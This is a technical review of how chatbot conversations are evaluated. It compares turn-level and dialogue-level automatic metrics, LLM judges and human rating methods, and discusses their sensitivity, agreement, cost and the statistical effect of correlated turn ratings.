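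*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) directly accounts for how lenient or strict each user is. Its LLM judge receives the user's profile and a memory of their other sessions, and predicts that user's rating of each reply. The judge first decides whether the reply meets the user's minimum standard. If it does, the reply scores at least 4, and the judge checks whether it also meets the user's standard for excellence. If the reply falls short of the minimum, the judge scores it from 1 to 3 depending on how serious the fault is.

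The joint model's turn estimates are easy to interpret because they use the experts' 1-to-5 scale. Its main drawback is that training requires ratings at both levels, and a new service may need more of them. Bodigutla and colleagues tested a separate turn-level model on a film-booking service with 450 dialogues. Its estimates correlated with expert ratings at 0.55 when the training data contained no dialogues from that service, 0.67 when it contained 10% of them, and 0.78 when it contained 90%.

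### Learning from damaged conversations

Developers can also train a model without any human ratings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DynaEval*, did this for open-domain chat, with a single network for both levels. They took real conversations between people and made damaged copies, either by replacing one message with a message from another conversation or by shuffling one speaker's messages. The network learned to give the original a higher score than the copy:

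$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{damaged}})\bigr)$$

The loss is zero once the original leads by at least 1.

DynaEval represents a conversation as a graph that links each message to the messages around it. Each link's type depends on who sent the two messages and which came first. A neural network updates its representation of each message using the messages linked to it, averages these representations, and converts the average into one score for the conversation.

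On the FED conversations described earlier, DynaEval's scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with people's overall ratings of dialogues and 0.26 with their overall ratings of single replies. Agreement between people was 0.83 and 0.82, respectively. Pooling the scores of purely turn-level metrics gave at most 0.29 for dialogues. However, reading the whole dialogue doesn't guarantee a high correlation. S-DiCoh, an older dialogue-level model trained on the same kind of damaged conversations, had a correlation of −0.07.

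The training method also limits which faults DynaEval can detect. The network can learn to recognize incoherence from misplaced messages, but not what makes a conversation interesting or well written. The correlation was 0.42 for the coherence of dialogues, 0.33 for their diversity, and only 0.10 for the fluency of single replies.

DynaEval's scores are hard to interpret on their own because training fixes only the gap between two conversations' scores, so no particular value means "good". The network also doesn't compute the dialogue score from turn scores. To score a single reply, an evaluator would presumably have to score the conversation up to and including that reply as a short dialogue.

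*FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) drops turn scores and instead rates the whole conversation for coherence, likability and topic depth, then averages the three. Its training pairs also come from conversations between people and need no human ratings. For likability, programs select conversations with few contradictions or many positive messages as the better examples.

In one FED conversation, a chatbot claims to eat only kebabs because the meat powers its machinery, and answers "That's just the way it is" when the user asks why kebabs are special. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the conversation 0.8 for coherence, 0.3 for likability and 0.2 for topic depth. FineD-Eval's scores were 0.61, 0.19 and 0.06. A developer could see from these scores that the chatbot was coherent but dull, though not which replies lowered the scores.

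Zhang and colleagues conclude that dialogue-level metrics generally work better than averaged turn-level ones. The next table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings across several qualities. DEAM is the strongest earlier dialogue-level metric in their comparison.

| Test set | Messages per dialogue | Best averaged turn-level metric | DEAM | FineD-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 13 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
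| DSTC9-Interactive | 28 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Persona-Eval | 16 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The evidence for this conclusion is strong only on FED, which is by far the smallest of the three test sets. On the other two, an averaged turn-level metric beats DEAM and comes within a few points of FineD-Eval. Zhang and colleagues also used FED's human ratings to choose which three qualities to measure, which probably favours their metric there. The metrics differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they score turns or whole dialogues. The comparison included only the plain mean of turn scores, so a better aggregation rule might have closed some of the gap.

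These metrics had to truncate long conversations because their text encoders could read only a limited amount of text. Large language models have mostly removed this limit and can also supply the training labels. *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025) describes an evaluator that learns from several LLM judges. Its prompt for single ratings lists ten qualities, from accuracy to creativity, but the output is one score from 1 to 10 for the whole dialogue, with no scores for individual turns.

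### Notes on each turn before the rating

An LLM judge can consider both levels in one pass if instructed to. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that first writes a short observation about every reply, then summarises the strengths and weaknesses of the conversation, and finally rates it from 1 to 5 on each of six rubrics, which cover progress on the task and adaptation to the user. The judge gives a reason for each rating that refers to the summary.

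This judge writes its observations before it rates, so they can influence the rating, whereas TD-EVAL's judge must give its score first. But no formula connects the observations to the rating, so this judge could list three serious faults and still give a 5.

One CoReflect example shows why the summary step is necessary. A user asks for results in a table. The model provides one, but a few turns later it goes back to paragraphs, although the content is still correct. A note on the later reply alone might record only that it is accurate.

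This fault was common enough that CoReflect changed one of its rubrics to cover it. After each round of conversations, a second language model groups the judge's reasons into recurring patterns and rewrites the rubrics. It also changes the simulated users' instructions so that these users test the weaknesses it found.

Li and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on conversations from 40 combinations of user and scenario. Over three rounds, agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.56 and then 0.59, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The average difference between the judge's score and the mean human score fell from 0.70 to 0.51 points.

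These results do not show whether the turn-by-turn notes help, because the judge used the same three steps in every round and no comparison left out the notes. The improvement presumably comes from the revised rubrics, but that isn't certain, because the human annotators used them too and each round had new conversations. A simple test would be to give the same judge the same conversations and final rubrics, with and without the instruction to write notes.

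*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) includes prompts in which the judge summarises the conversation or answers a fixed set of questions before giving a score from 0 to 10. These steps cover the whole conversation, or the parts relevant to a question, rather than each reply in turn. For pairs of audio recordings, the same paper splits the conversations into overlapping snippets and compares them, and the conversation with more winning snippets wins. Like the share of good turns, this rule ignores how large each win is, so a conversation could win overall by being slightly better in most snippets, despite a terrible failure in one.

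CoReflect requires only initial rubrics, descriptions of users and scenarios, and access to language models, so it can run without human ratings. Its notes on individual replies are text, which a developer can read but would have to convert into scores to find the worst turn in a thousand dialogues.

### Turn gains that add up exactly

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, June 2026) connects turns and dialogue much more strictly. It presents a measure of how much new and relevant information each reply adds, designed for conversations in which the user wants to find something out.

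The method divides each reply into sentences and uses an embedding model (another name for a sentence encoder) to turn sentence $i$ of turn $t$ into a vector $z_{t,i}$. It gives the sentence a weight $w_{t,i}$ that grows with its similarity to the user's latest message and is zero if they are unrelated. A matrix $J$ keeps track of what the system has covered so far:

$$J_t = J_{t-1} + \sum_i \frac{w_{t,i}}{\sigma^2}\, z_{t,i}\, z_{t,i}^{\top}$$

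Here $\sigma^2$ is a constant that sets how much a sentence can count. The gain from turn $t$ is

$$G_t = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det J_t}{\det J_{t-1}}$$

The determinant grows a lot when a sentence covers something new and only a little when it repeats what the system has already said. The gain is the reduction in uncertainty about the answer, if that uncertainty follows a normal distribution.

The dialogue score is the sum of the gains, and this sum depends only on the first and last matrices. Each determinant in between appears once on top of a fraction and once underneath, so it cancels:

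$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det J_T}{\det J_0}$$

The gains therefore add up to the dialogue total by construction. He and colleagues also prove that no gain can be negative.

A made-up hotel enquiry illustrates the arithmetic. It has only two directions of meaning, price and location. Each reply is one fully relevant sentence, $\sigma^2$ is 1, and $J$ starts at 1 in both directions.

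| Turn | Content of the reply | $J$ for price | $J$ for location | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The price | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | The price again | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | The location | 3 | 2 | 0.35 |

The total is 0.90, which is half the natural logarithm of 6. Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and sentences about price and location would overlap.

The gains are readable, but they don't measure quality. A clear summary at the end of a long conversation would gain little because it repeats earlier information. False information can gain as much as true information. In the invented bookings, P's promise of free cancellation would gain about as much as Q's correct statement of the terms. Since gains are never negative, the total would not fall if the agent later contradicted itself.

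He and colleagues state that the measure doesn't cover factual accuracy. But they found that, with some settings, it rated an original reply better than a factually corrupted version in 85% to 93% of cases. Other settings did much worse.

He and colleagues tested the dialogue totals by checking how often the higher-scoring conversation was also the one that the preference labels favoured. The two agreed 84% of the time on MT-Bench, 66% on Chatbot Arena and 72% on UltraFeedback, three widely used collections of chatbot answers. The best of six LLM judges, all models from 2025, reached 82%, 66% and 71%. When they added up the similarities between replies and context without reducing the credit for repetition, agreement on MT-Bench fell to 44.5%, which is worse than guessing.

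The score also depends on more than length. Adding new relevant content to replies changed it by 5.70, while padding them with irrelevant text changed it by 0.03 and repetition by 0.11. But a user who wanted a short answer might not welcome the extra content.

The benchmark results concern the totals, so they don't show whether people would agree with the gain assigned to each turn. MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, so they are also a weak test of how the measure behaves in long dialogues. The measure is practical because it needs only the conversation text and an embedding model, with no ratings, reference answers or training.

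### ATOD-Eval: a different unit for each measure

ATOD-Eval, the set of measures that accompanies the *ATOD* benchmark, measures turns, user goals and whole dialogues separately and does not combine the results into a total score. This suits conversations in which the user starts several tasks, interrupts them and returns to them later. The benchmark contains 1,000 artificial dialogues with an average of 27 turns and 6.5 goals. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the dialogues and labelled the status of every goal at every turn, for example as open, pending, completed or failed.

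*ATOD* reports results separately for medium dialogues, which average 17 turns, and complex ones, which average 34.

| Measure | Unit | Calculation | Medium | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each reply | Average rating from an LLM judge, divided by the maximum of 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Memory recall | Each turn in which a goal changes status | Share of cases in which the tracking program retrieves the right earlier information | 0.91 | 0.74 |
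| Proactivity | Each reply that raises a goal the user did not mention in that turn | Share that are both supported by the context and helpful | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Goal completion | Each goal | Completed goals divided by completed and failed goals | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Turns to completion | Each goal | Average number of turns until the goal succeeds or fails | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| Coherence | The whole dialogue | Rating from 1 to 5 by an LLM judge | 4.40 | 4.45 |

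Goal completion leaves out goals that are still waiting for something else. If the agent books a hotel, fails to book a flight and can't arrange an airport ride without a flight, the score is one out of two. This avoids counting one failure twice, but an agent could complete one easy goal, leave five others open and score 100%.

Memory recall falls sharply in complex dialogues, while relevance and coherence rise slightly. The dialogues are fixed, and the experiments test programs that track the goals through them. Recall therefore measures the tracking program, and relevance and coherence measure the text that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. An experiment with live agents would be needed to show whether reply ratings overlook an agent's memory problems.

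The turn-level relevance score and the dialogue-level coherence score both correlate weakly with goal completion. The rank correlation for relevance is 0.29 in medium dialogues and 0.09 in complex ones, while for coherence it is −0.08 and 0.25. This could mean that the measures capture different things, but *ATOD* warns that noise or a lack of variation could also produce low correlations. Completion varies little when more than 90% of the goals succeed.

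Measuring relevance and coherence requires only an LLM judge and a record of the goals, but measuring memory recall requires correct labels for what the system should remember at each point, which a developer would rarely have for live conversations. One author checked 2,880 of the automatic judgements by hand and agreed with 94% overall, but with only 82% of those about whether an unrequested suggestion was helpful. If a hotel booking never went through, a developer can use the status labels to find the turn at which it became pending and see what the agent was waiting for.

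## Which level gives better human ratings, and at what cost?

Researchers usually test an automatic evaluation method by comparing it with human ratings, as in most of the experiments above, but those ratings depend partly on whether people judge single replies or whole dialogues. Two studies from 2022 collected both kinds of judgement on the same open-domain chatbots, and neither level was better for every purpose. Whole-dialogue ratings were a cheap way to get an overall verdict. Turn-level judgements were better for finding replies that made little sense in context and identifying what kind of fault a chatbot had.

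### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research compared five ways of collecting judgements from crowd workers to see how sensitive each was, meaning how readily it detects a real difference between two systems. In the live conversations, the worker and the bot sent six messages each.

| Method | What the worker does |
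|---|---|
| Turn comparison | Chats with two bots at once and picks the better of their two replies at every turn. The conversation continues from the chosen reply |
| Dialogue comparison | Reads two finished conversations, each between a person and a different bot, and picks the better bot |
| Dialogue comparison, self-chat | Does the same with conversations in which each bot talks to itself |
| Turn rating | Chats with one bot and marks each reply yes or no |
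| Dialogue rating | Rates that bot from 1 to 5 at the end of the same chat |

Workers judged which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. Every comparison involved BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and one of three close relatives:

- the same model without a rule that made every reply at least 20 tokens (short pieces of text) long
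- a smaller version with 90 million parameters
- a model of the same size that had learned from Reddit posts but had no further training on dialogues, so its replies made less sense in context

Smith and colleagues expected the large BlenderBot to win each time and took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. For the methods that rate one bot at a time, they drew random samples of ratings for both bots and counted how often BlenderBot scored higher. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates in percent.

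| Difference between the bots | Question | Turn comparison | Dialogue comparison | Dialogue comparison, self-chat | Turn rating | Dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Preference | 74 | 77 | 82 | 55 | 58 |
| | Human-like | 79 | 77 | 83 | 52 | 59 |
| | Interesting | 84 | 85 | 73 | 60 | 65 |
| Model size | Preference | 49 | 56 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| | Human-like | 54 | 61 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
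| | Interesting | 55 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 64 |
| Dialogue training | Preference | 93 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 71 |
| | Human-like | 93 | 54 | 61 | 62 | 73 |
| | Interesting | 85 | 59 | 64 | 60 | 70 |

A different method did best on each pair of bots. Turn comparison was clearly best when one bot lacked dialogue training, probably because a nonsensical reply is more obvious during a conversation than when reading it later. Comparing whole dialogues worked well when the bots differed in reply length, since the difference is easy to see in side-by-side transcripts. Model size had a small effect by every method, and dialogue ratings detected it best. In their written reasons, workers often used words like "detailed" when they preferred the bot with longer replies, and "flows" or "contradicts" when they preferred the bot with dialogue training, which fits this account.

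Smith and colleagues treat these patterns as tentative because they have only three pairs. A high win rate also doesn't prove that a method is right. If workers like long replies, a side-by-side comparison will strengthen that preference, even if people who use the bot every day would find them tiresome.

Another limitation of turn comparison is that each bot soon has to build on the other's messages, because the conversation continues from whichever reply the worker picks. The other bot's replies help a bot that tends to lose track of the conversation, and a bot that tends to repeat itself has fewer chances to do so. The method therefore tests how well a bot continues a conversation partly written by another bot.

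### Counting replies or counting conversations

The gap between 93% and 70% exaggerates the advantage of turn comparison. For the turn methods, the table counts each conversation as one win for the bot that did better on most of the replies in it. It also leaves out the first reply in turn comparisons and the first two in turn ratings. The next table shows how these choices changed BlenderBot's win rate on the preference question in turn comparisons.

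| Difference between the bots | All replies (%) | Without the first reply (%) | Without the first reply, one win per conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 63 | 67 | 74 |
| Model size | 48 | 52 | 49 |
| Dialogue training | 80 | 82 | 93 |

A majority vote magnifies a consistent lead. A bot with an independent 67% chance of winning each of five replies wins the majority in about 80% of conversations. Turn comparison still beats dialogue comparison on the pair that differs in training when individual replies are counted, but only by 82% to 70%.

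Dropping the first reply was reasonable because it was usually a greeting. The large BlenderBot won only 26% of first replies against the small one, perhaps because it began with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. But Smith and colleagues chose which turns to keep after seeing where the bots differed most, which probably makes the turn methods look a little better than they would in a new study.

Counting one win per conversation also makes the result less precise, since it reduces five or six judgements to one. To measure precision, the researchers split the ratings into blocks that each took 45 minutes of workers' time. The table gives the standard deviations of the win rate across these blocks, in percentage points.

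| Method | Reply length | Model size | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn comparison, counting replies | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Turn comparison, counting conversations | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Dialogue comparison, self-chat | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Turn rating, counting replies | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Turn rating, counting conversations | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogue rating | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Smith and colleagues consider the variability of dialogue ratings a drawback. Dialogue ratings vary somewhat more than turn ratings, mainly because a six-turn chat yields only one dialogue rating.

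Since every block took the same amount of work, combining the two tables gives a rough measure of how clearly each method separates two models in 45 minutes. On the pair that differs in training, turn comparison (counting replies) put BlenderBot about 30 points above an even split, averaged over the three questions. Dividing by the standard deviation of 11 gives 2.8. Self-chat comparison put it only 14 points above, but with a standard deviation of 6, which gives 2.3. For the pair that differs in reply length, the figures are 1.8 for turn comparison and 3.3 for self-chat comparison. Each standard deviation comes from only about eight blocks, so small differences mean little, but turn comparison's best result is much less impressive after accounting for its greater noise.

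### Hours of work

Turn comparisons took an average of 5.7 hours of workers' time for each pair of bots and each question, and dialogue comparisons took 6.0 hours. Rating one bot at a time took 4.4 hours per bot, but this covered both turn and dialogue ratings on all three questions. Answering all three questions about one pair would therefore take about 17 hours with turn comparisons, 18 with dialogue comparisons and 9 with single-bot ratings. These totals are based on the hours the study used, which did not give each method equal precision. The 6.0 hours of dialogue comparisons produced 324 judgements on average, while each set of dialogue ratings had only 68.

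Comparing bots in pairs takes more work as the number of bots grows. Ten bots form 45 pairs but need only ten sets of single-bot ratings. Comparing one fixed bot with each of the others reduces the 45 pairs to nine.

Single-bot ratings, however, are hard to compare over time. Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings for all four bots at the same time because scores depended heavily on the day of collection, probably because different workers were available. A developer who gets an average of 4.2 for a new version can't safely compare it with the 4.0 that the old version got three months earlier, so the old version has to be rated again. Dialogue comparisons also need new judgements, but they can reuse the old version's conversations.

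Dialogue ratings also gave more weight to later replies, so a bot that starts badly and recovers would probably score higher on them than on an average of turn ratings.

### Two ways of mixing the levels

Because no method was best on every pair, the study also tested combinations of methods. One combination used one turn comparison for every five self-chat dialogue comparisons.

| Difference between the bots | Turn comparison, counting replies (%) | Dialogue comparison, self-chat (%) | Mixture (%) |
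|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 67 | 82 | 80 |
| Model size | 52 | 55 | 54 |
| Dialogue training | 82 | 66 | 69 |

In the preference results, the mixture gained three points over self-chat comparison on the pair that differs in training and lost one or two on the others. Its win rate is a weighted average of the other two methods' win rates. For reply length, for example, it is $(67 + 5 \times 82)/6 = 79.5$. The average always lies between the two, so mixing can't produce a higher win rate than the better method, but it protects a developer who doesn't know which method suits a pair of bots.

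Combining the two kinds of single-bot rating worked better. The same worker gave each conversation both turn ratings and a dialogue rating, so Smith and colleagues could average them conversation by conversation. When they weighted the dialogue rating five or ten times as heavily, they found significant differences a little sooner than with dialogue ratings alone and much sooner than with turn ratings alone. Presumably some of the random error in the two ratings cancels out.

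### ABC-Eval: yes/no labels for sixteen behaviours

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared four methods on longer conversations. They recruited 46 students, who held 400 dialogues with four chatbots, 100 with each. The dialogues averaged 30 messages, or about 15 replies from the bot. Professional annotators who had not taken part then judged the dialogues in four ways:

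- **Dialogue ratings:** one score from 1 to 5 for each of eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality.
- **Turn ratings:** the same eight scores for every reply.
- **Comparisons:** a choice between two dialogues on each of the eight qualities.
- **ABC-Eval:** yes/no labels that record whether each reply shows any of 16 behaviours.

The behaviours labelled in ABC-Eval, the researchers' own method, include ignoring the user, getting a fact wrong, showing empathy and changing the subject. Three of the behaviours are faults that depend on earlier turns: the bot contradicts itself, contradicts what the user said, or repeats itself. The FED questionnaire described earlier covered consistency and diversity only for the whole dialogue. ABC-Eval shows that annotators can also record such faults at the turn level if the label requires them to check earlier turns.

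The researchers needed several attempts to make the labels reliable. In the first pilot, annotators handled up to nine labels at once, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18. The researchers then split the work into tasks with at most four labels each. Among annotators with graduate-level education, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50, although the dialogues had also changed. The researchers also added a training session for each task, in which annotators labelled three practice conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. Annotators who still made too many errors on the third conversation could not continue.

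In the main study, two annotators judged 100 of the dialogues independently. They agreed more on most ABC-Eval labels than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Turn ratings, dialogue ratings and comparisons had similar agreement, so judging single replies did not by itself make people more consistent. ABC-Eval's higher agreement probably came from its narrower questions. Its annotators' training may also have helped, since Finch and colleagues describe no similar training for the other three methods.

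### Detecting differences and telling faults apart

The four chatbots form six pairs. To compare the labels' sensitivity, Finch and colleagues counted how many of the six pairs showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level on each label. They used 32 dialogues per bot, or 32 pairs of dialogues for each comparison between bots.

| Method | Number of labels | Average number of differences found per label, out of 6 | Differences found in overall quality |
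|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-Eval | 16 | 3.3 | (no such label) |
| Turn ratings | 8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Dialogue ratings | 8 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Comparisons | 8 | 0.8 | 1 |

ABC-Eval's average covers labels that performed very differently. The label for factual errors distinguished all six pairs of bots, while the one for antisocial replies distinguished none, because the bots hardly ever produced such replies.

Dialogue comparisons came last here, although they had done well in the Facebook study. The small number of judgements probably explains much of this. With 32 pairs and no ties, one bot has to win at least 23 times, or 72%, for the difference to be significant. The Facebook study had about ten times as many judgements for each pair of bots and question. Comparing dialogues in pairs may therefore be a good method that needs a lot of data.

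The researchers also tested how well each method captures what makes a conversation good, by using its labels to predict the quality rating from the student who had taken part. ABC-Eval predicted this rating best, and most of its useful labels added information that the others did not. Dialogue-level scores overlapped more. Someone who likes a conversation may well rate it highly for consistency, relevance and engagement alike, so a developer learns little more from the separate scores than from one of them. ABC-Eval had the advantage of 16 labels, against seven for each of the other methods, but the measure of fit penalised labels that added nothing.

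The yes/no labels are also easier to act on. Finch and colleagues report that 15% to 20% of the bots' replies violated common sense, about 10% ignored the user, and about 5% contained a contradiction or repetition. A low dialogue rating for consistency would not have separated contradictions from repetition, or shown how often either occurred. (The chatbots date from 2021 or earlier, so these rates say little about current ones.)

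### What the minutes pay for

The table shows the median time for each method and the estimated cost of annotating all 400 dialogues at $20 an hour.

| Method | Annotator's time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue ratings | 2.8 minutes per dialogue | $374 |
| Comparisons | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |
| ABC-Eval, final selection of labels | 15.2 minutes per dialogue | $2,023 |
| Turn ratings | 19.9 minutes per dialogue | $2,658 |
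| ABC-Eval, all 16 labels | 25.6 minutes per dialogue | $3,414 |

The paper says comparisons took 4.4 minutes per dialogue, but the cost is consistent with that figure only if it covers a pair of dialogues. Comparisons therefore took the least time of any method, about 2.2 minutes per dialogue.

Turn ratings took seven times as long as dialogue ratings, mostly because each of the eight turn-level qualities was a separate task, so annotators had to go through every conversation eight times. Rating one quality took about 2.5 minutes per conversation, or 10 seconds per reply. All eight dialogue ratings together took 2.8 minutes, and annotators presumably spent most of that time reading the conversation. If a developer wants only a score for overall quality, rating every reply should take about as long as rating the dialogue.

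Collecting each conversation also took about 8 minutes of a student's time. Including this, a dialogue took 11 minutes with all eight dialogue ratings and 28 minutes with all eight turn ratings, so the ratio falls from seven to about two and a half.

The type of annotator also affects the price. Finch and colleagues had hoped to use students and crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk at $10 an hour, but too few students took part and too few crowd workers passed the training. Only the professional annotators, at $20 an hour, finished a trial of five conversations within two weeks. Developers who want detailed turn-level labels may have to pay for more skilled people, while almost anyone can say how much they liked a conversation.

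Despite ABC-Eval's strong results, the paper suggests that dialogue ratings may be the most cost-effective and robust way to measure overall quality. It recommends adding ABC-Eval labels to find a chatbot's specific strengths and weaknesses. This makes sense because the main fault of the dialogue ratings was overlap among the eight scores, which doesn't matter when only an overall score is needed.

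The sensitivity results support this advice less clearly. With 32 dialogues per bot, dialogue ratings of overall quality showed only one of the six differences, while turn ratings showed four. A developer can compensate by rating more dialogues, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. Finch and colleagues calculate that 100 dialogues per bot give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference on the 5-point scale, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting a 0.2-point difference would take about 400.

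### Why turn ratings contain less information than they seem to

The advantage of turn ratings may also be smaller than these counts suggest, because ratings from the same dialogue are not independent. They share a user, a topic and usually a rater. A misunderstanding at turn 2 can spoil turns 3 and 4, and a rater who likes long replies may pick the longer one at every turn.

Suppose each rating has a variance of $\sigma^2$, and any two ratings from the same dialogue have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average of $m$ ratings is then

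$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If the ratings were independent, $\rho$ would be 0 and the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$. Correlation multiplies this variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

For 100 dialogues with six rated replies each and a correlation of 0.3 between ratings in the same dialogue, the design effect is $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$. The 600 ratings therefore contain as much information as 240 independent ones. This is more than the 100 ratings from rating each dialogue once, so rating turns adds information, but far less than 600 independent ratings would. A standard significance test that treats all 600 as independent would report a significant difference between two equally good systems about 21% of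 the time instead of the intended 5%.

The next table shows how many independent ratings one dialogue is worth.

| Replies rated per dialogue | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A dialogue never provides more information than $1/\rho$ independent ratings, however long it is. When the correlation is 0.3, that limit is 3.3 ratings. For a system-level score, collecting more dialogues is therefore usually better than rating more replies in each. At that correlation, rating six replies out of fifteen would provide most of the information from rating all fifteen, although the rater would still have to read the context.

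*CQA-Eval* (2025) found something similar with long answers to medical questions, where rating only part of each answer gave comparable results at half the cost. More detailed ratings improved agreement about whether the answers were correct, but not reliably on the other qualities. (Sampling suits only overall scores. A developer who is looking for rare faults has to check every reply.)

### Did the two studies allow for this?

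Neither study describes a correction for correlated ratings. Smith and colleagues counted every turn as a separate judgement when they estimated how many hours each method needs to reach significance. If each conversation had five counted replies and their ratings had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2, so turn comparison would need 2.2 times as much data as it would if the ratings were independent.

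The study does not report the correlation, but the win rates give some indication of it. In the comparison of reply lengths, BlenderBot won 67% of individual choices. If those choices had been independent, it would have won the majority in 80% of conversations, but it did so in 74%. Some correlation could explain the shortfall, but so could chance, since there were only about 40 conversations.

Dialogue comparisons have a similar problem, because the same conversation can appear in many pairs. Smith and colleagues allowed each possible pairing once, so 18 conversations from each bot would be enough for 324 judgements. The result could then depend heavily on whether those few conversations were typical.

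Finch and colleagues tested their ABC-Eval labels by comparing the proportions of turns that showed each behaviour. With 32 dialogues per bot, each proportion comes from about 480 replies. If replies in the same dialogue have a correlation of 0.3, those 480 provide only as much information as 92 independent replies, so some of the differences found may not be real. Of the 53 differences significant at the 5% level, 44 were also significant at the 1% level, but even those are sure to remain significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is about 0.05 or less.

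The paper does not state whether the tests on turn ratings compared single replies or the averages of whole dialogues. If they compared averages, the correlation between ratings within a dialogue did not distort the tests, and turn ratings' lead over dialogue ratings is more trustworthy.

Using dialogue averages is also the simplest remedy. The evaluator averages the turn ratings within each dialogue, then compares one system's 100 averages with the other's. This keeps the benefit of having several ratings per dialogue without treating the ratings as 600 separate pieces of evidence.

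Even with averaging, raters who judge many dialogues can skew the results. Finch and colleagues let each annotator judge up to 60 dialogues per task, so a few strict or generous people could have affected many of the scores at either level. The Facebook study avoided this by limiting each worker to one conversation for each combination of bot pair and question, or one per bot for the single-bot ratings.

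### Making whole-dialogue ratings repeatable

Dialogue ratings can be much more stable than the Facebook study suggests. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) designed a procedure for crowd workers and ran it twice to see whether it gave the same results. Each worker chatted with six bots, sending at least ten messages to each. After each chat, the worker used a sliding scale from 0 to 100 to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting."

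One of the six bots was deliberately bad. It picked replies at random from old dialogues and replaced some of the words. The researchers excluded workers who did not rate it significantly below the others, which removed 30% of the workers in the first run and 44% in the second. This check only required workers to notice an obvious difference, not to agree with each other. The researchers then adjusted each remaining worker's scores for their personal average and spread, so that harsh and generous raters counted equally.

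The test covered ten systems: five models, each with and without an invented personality. The overall scores from the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969, but the ranking changed slightly. The same system came first both times, while another moved from sixth to fourth, and the rank correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.90. For 82% of the pairs of systems, the two runs agreed on whether the difference was significant at the 5% level.

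The systems varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be with similar systems. Each score also pooled about 75 to 115 dialogues, and individual workers agreed much less. Among workers who passed the check, correlations between two who rated the same bots were most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Some of this disagreement was legitimate, because workers chose their own topics and a bot may be better at discussing films than football.

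Ji and colleagues did not collect turn ratings, so their results don't show that whole-dialogue ratings are more reliable than turn ratings. Their precautions would probably improve turn ratings too. But the study does show that dialogue ratings may be unreliable because workers were careless or used the scale inconsistently, which a developer can fix without switching to turn ratings.

A run with ten systems cost no more than $250, but workers earned only about $1.50 an hour (99 cents for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes in total). At the $20 an hour that Finch and colleagues paid, the first run would have cost about $3,400. Some of that money would have gone on discarded data, since only 1,075 of the run's 1,525 dialogues passed the check.

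### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated either comparison of methods with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer chatbots rarely produce replies that make no sense in context, so the case where turn comparison did best has probably become less common. Two current models may be more like the large and small BlenderBots, which were hard to tell apart by any method.

The closest recent evidence comes from *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that combine text and images, written with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same full-time workers rated single turns on four qualities and then the whole conversation on five. Agreement was 83% to 86% for turns and 81% to 84% for conversations. The small advantage for turns could come from the choice of qualities, since "text quality" may be easier to judge than "context awareness". The figures are also not corrected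 for chance, and the workers had to redo annotations with low consistency, which would raise agreement at both levels. Having workers explain their scores in writing seems to have helped more than the choice of level. It raised agreement by 2 to 5 points on the three qualities for which *InterMT* gives results.

*FACE* (2025) shows that rating both levels can be quick. In its dataset of conversations with recommendation chatbots, three workers rated each item, judging replies for relevance and interest and whole dialogues for five qualities, including task completion. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026), which describes the same data, reports 20,962 ratings of 467 dialogues. Each rating took about 8 seconds, so the three workers together spent about six minutes of paid time on each dialogue. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.44 across the seven qualities,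 which is moderate agreement.

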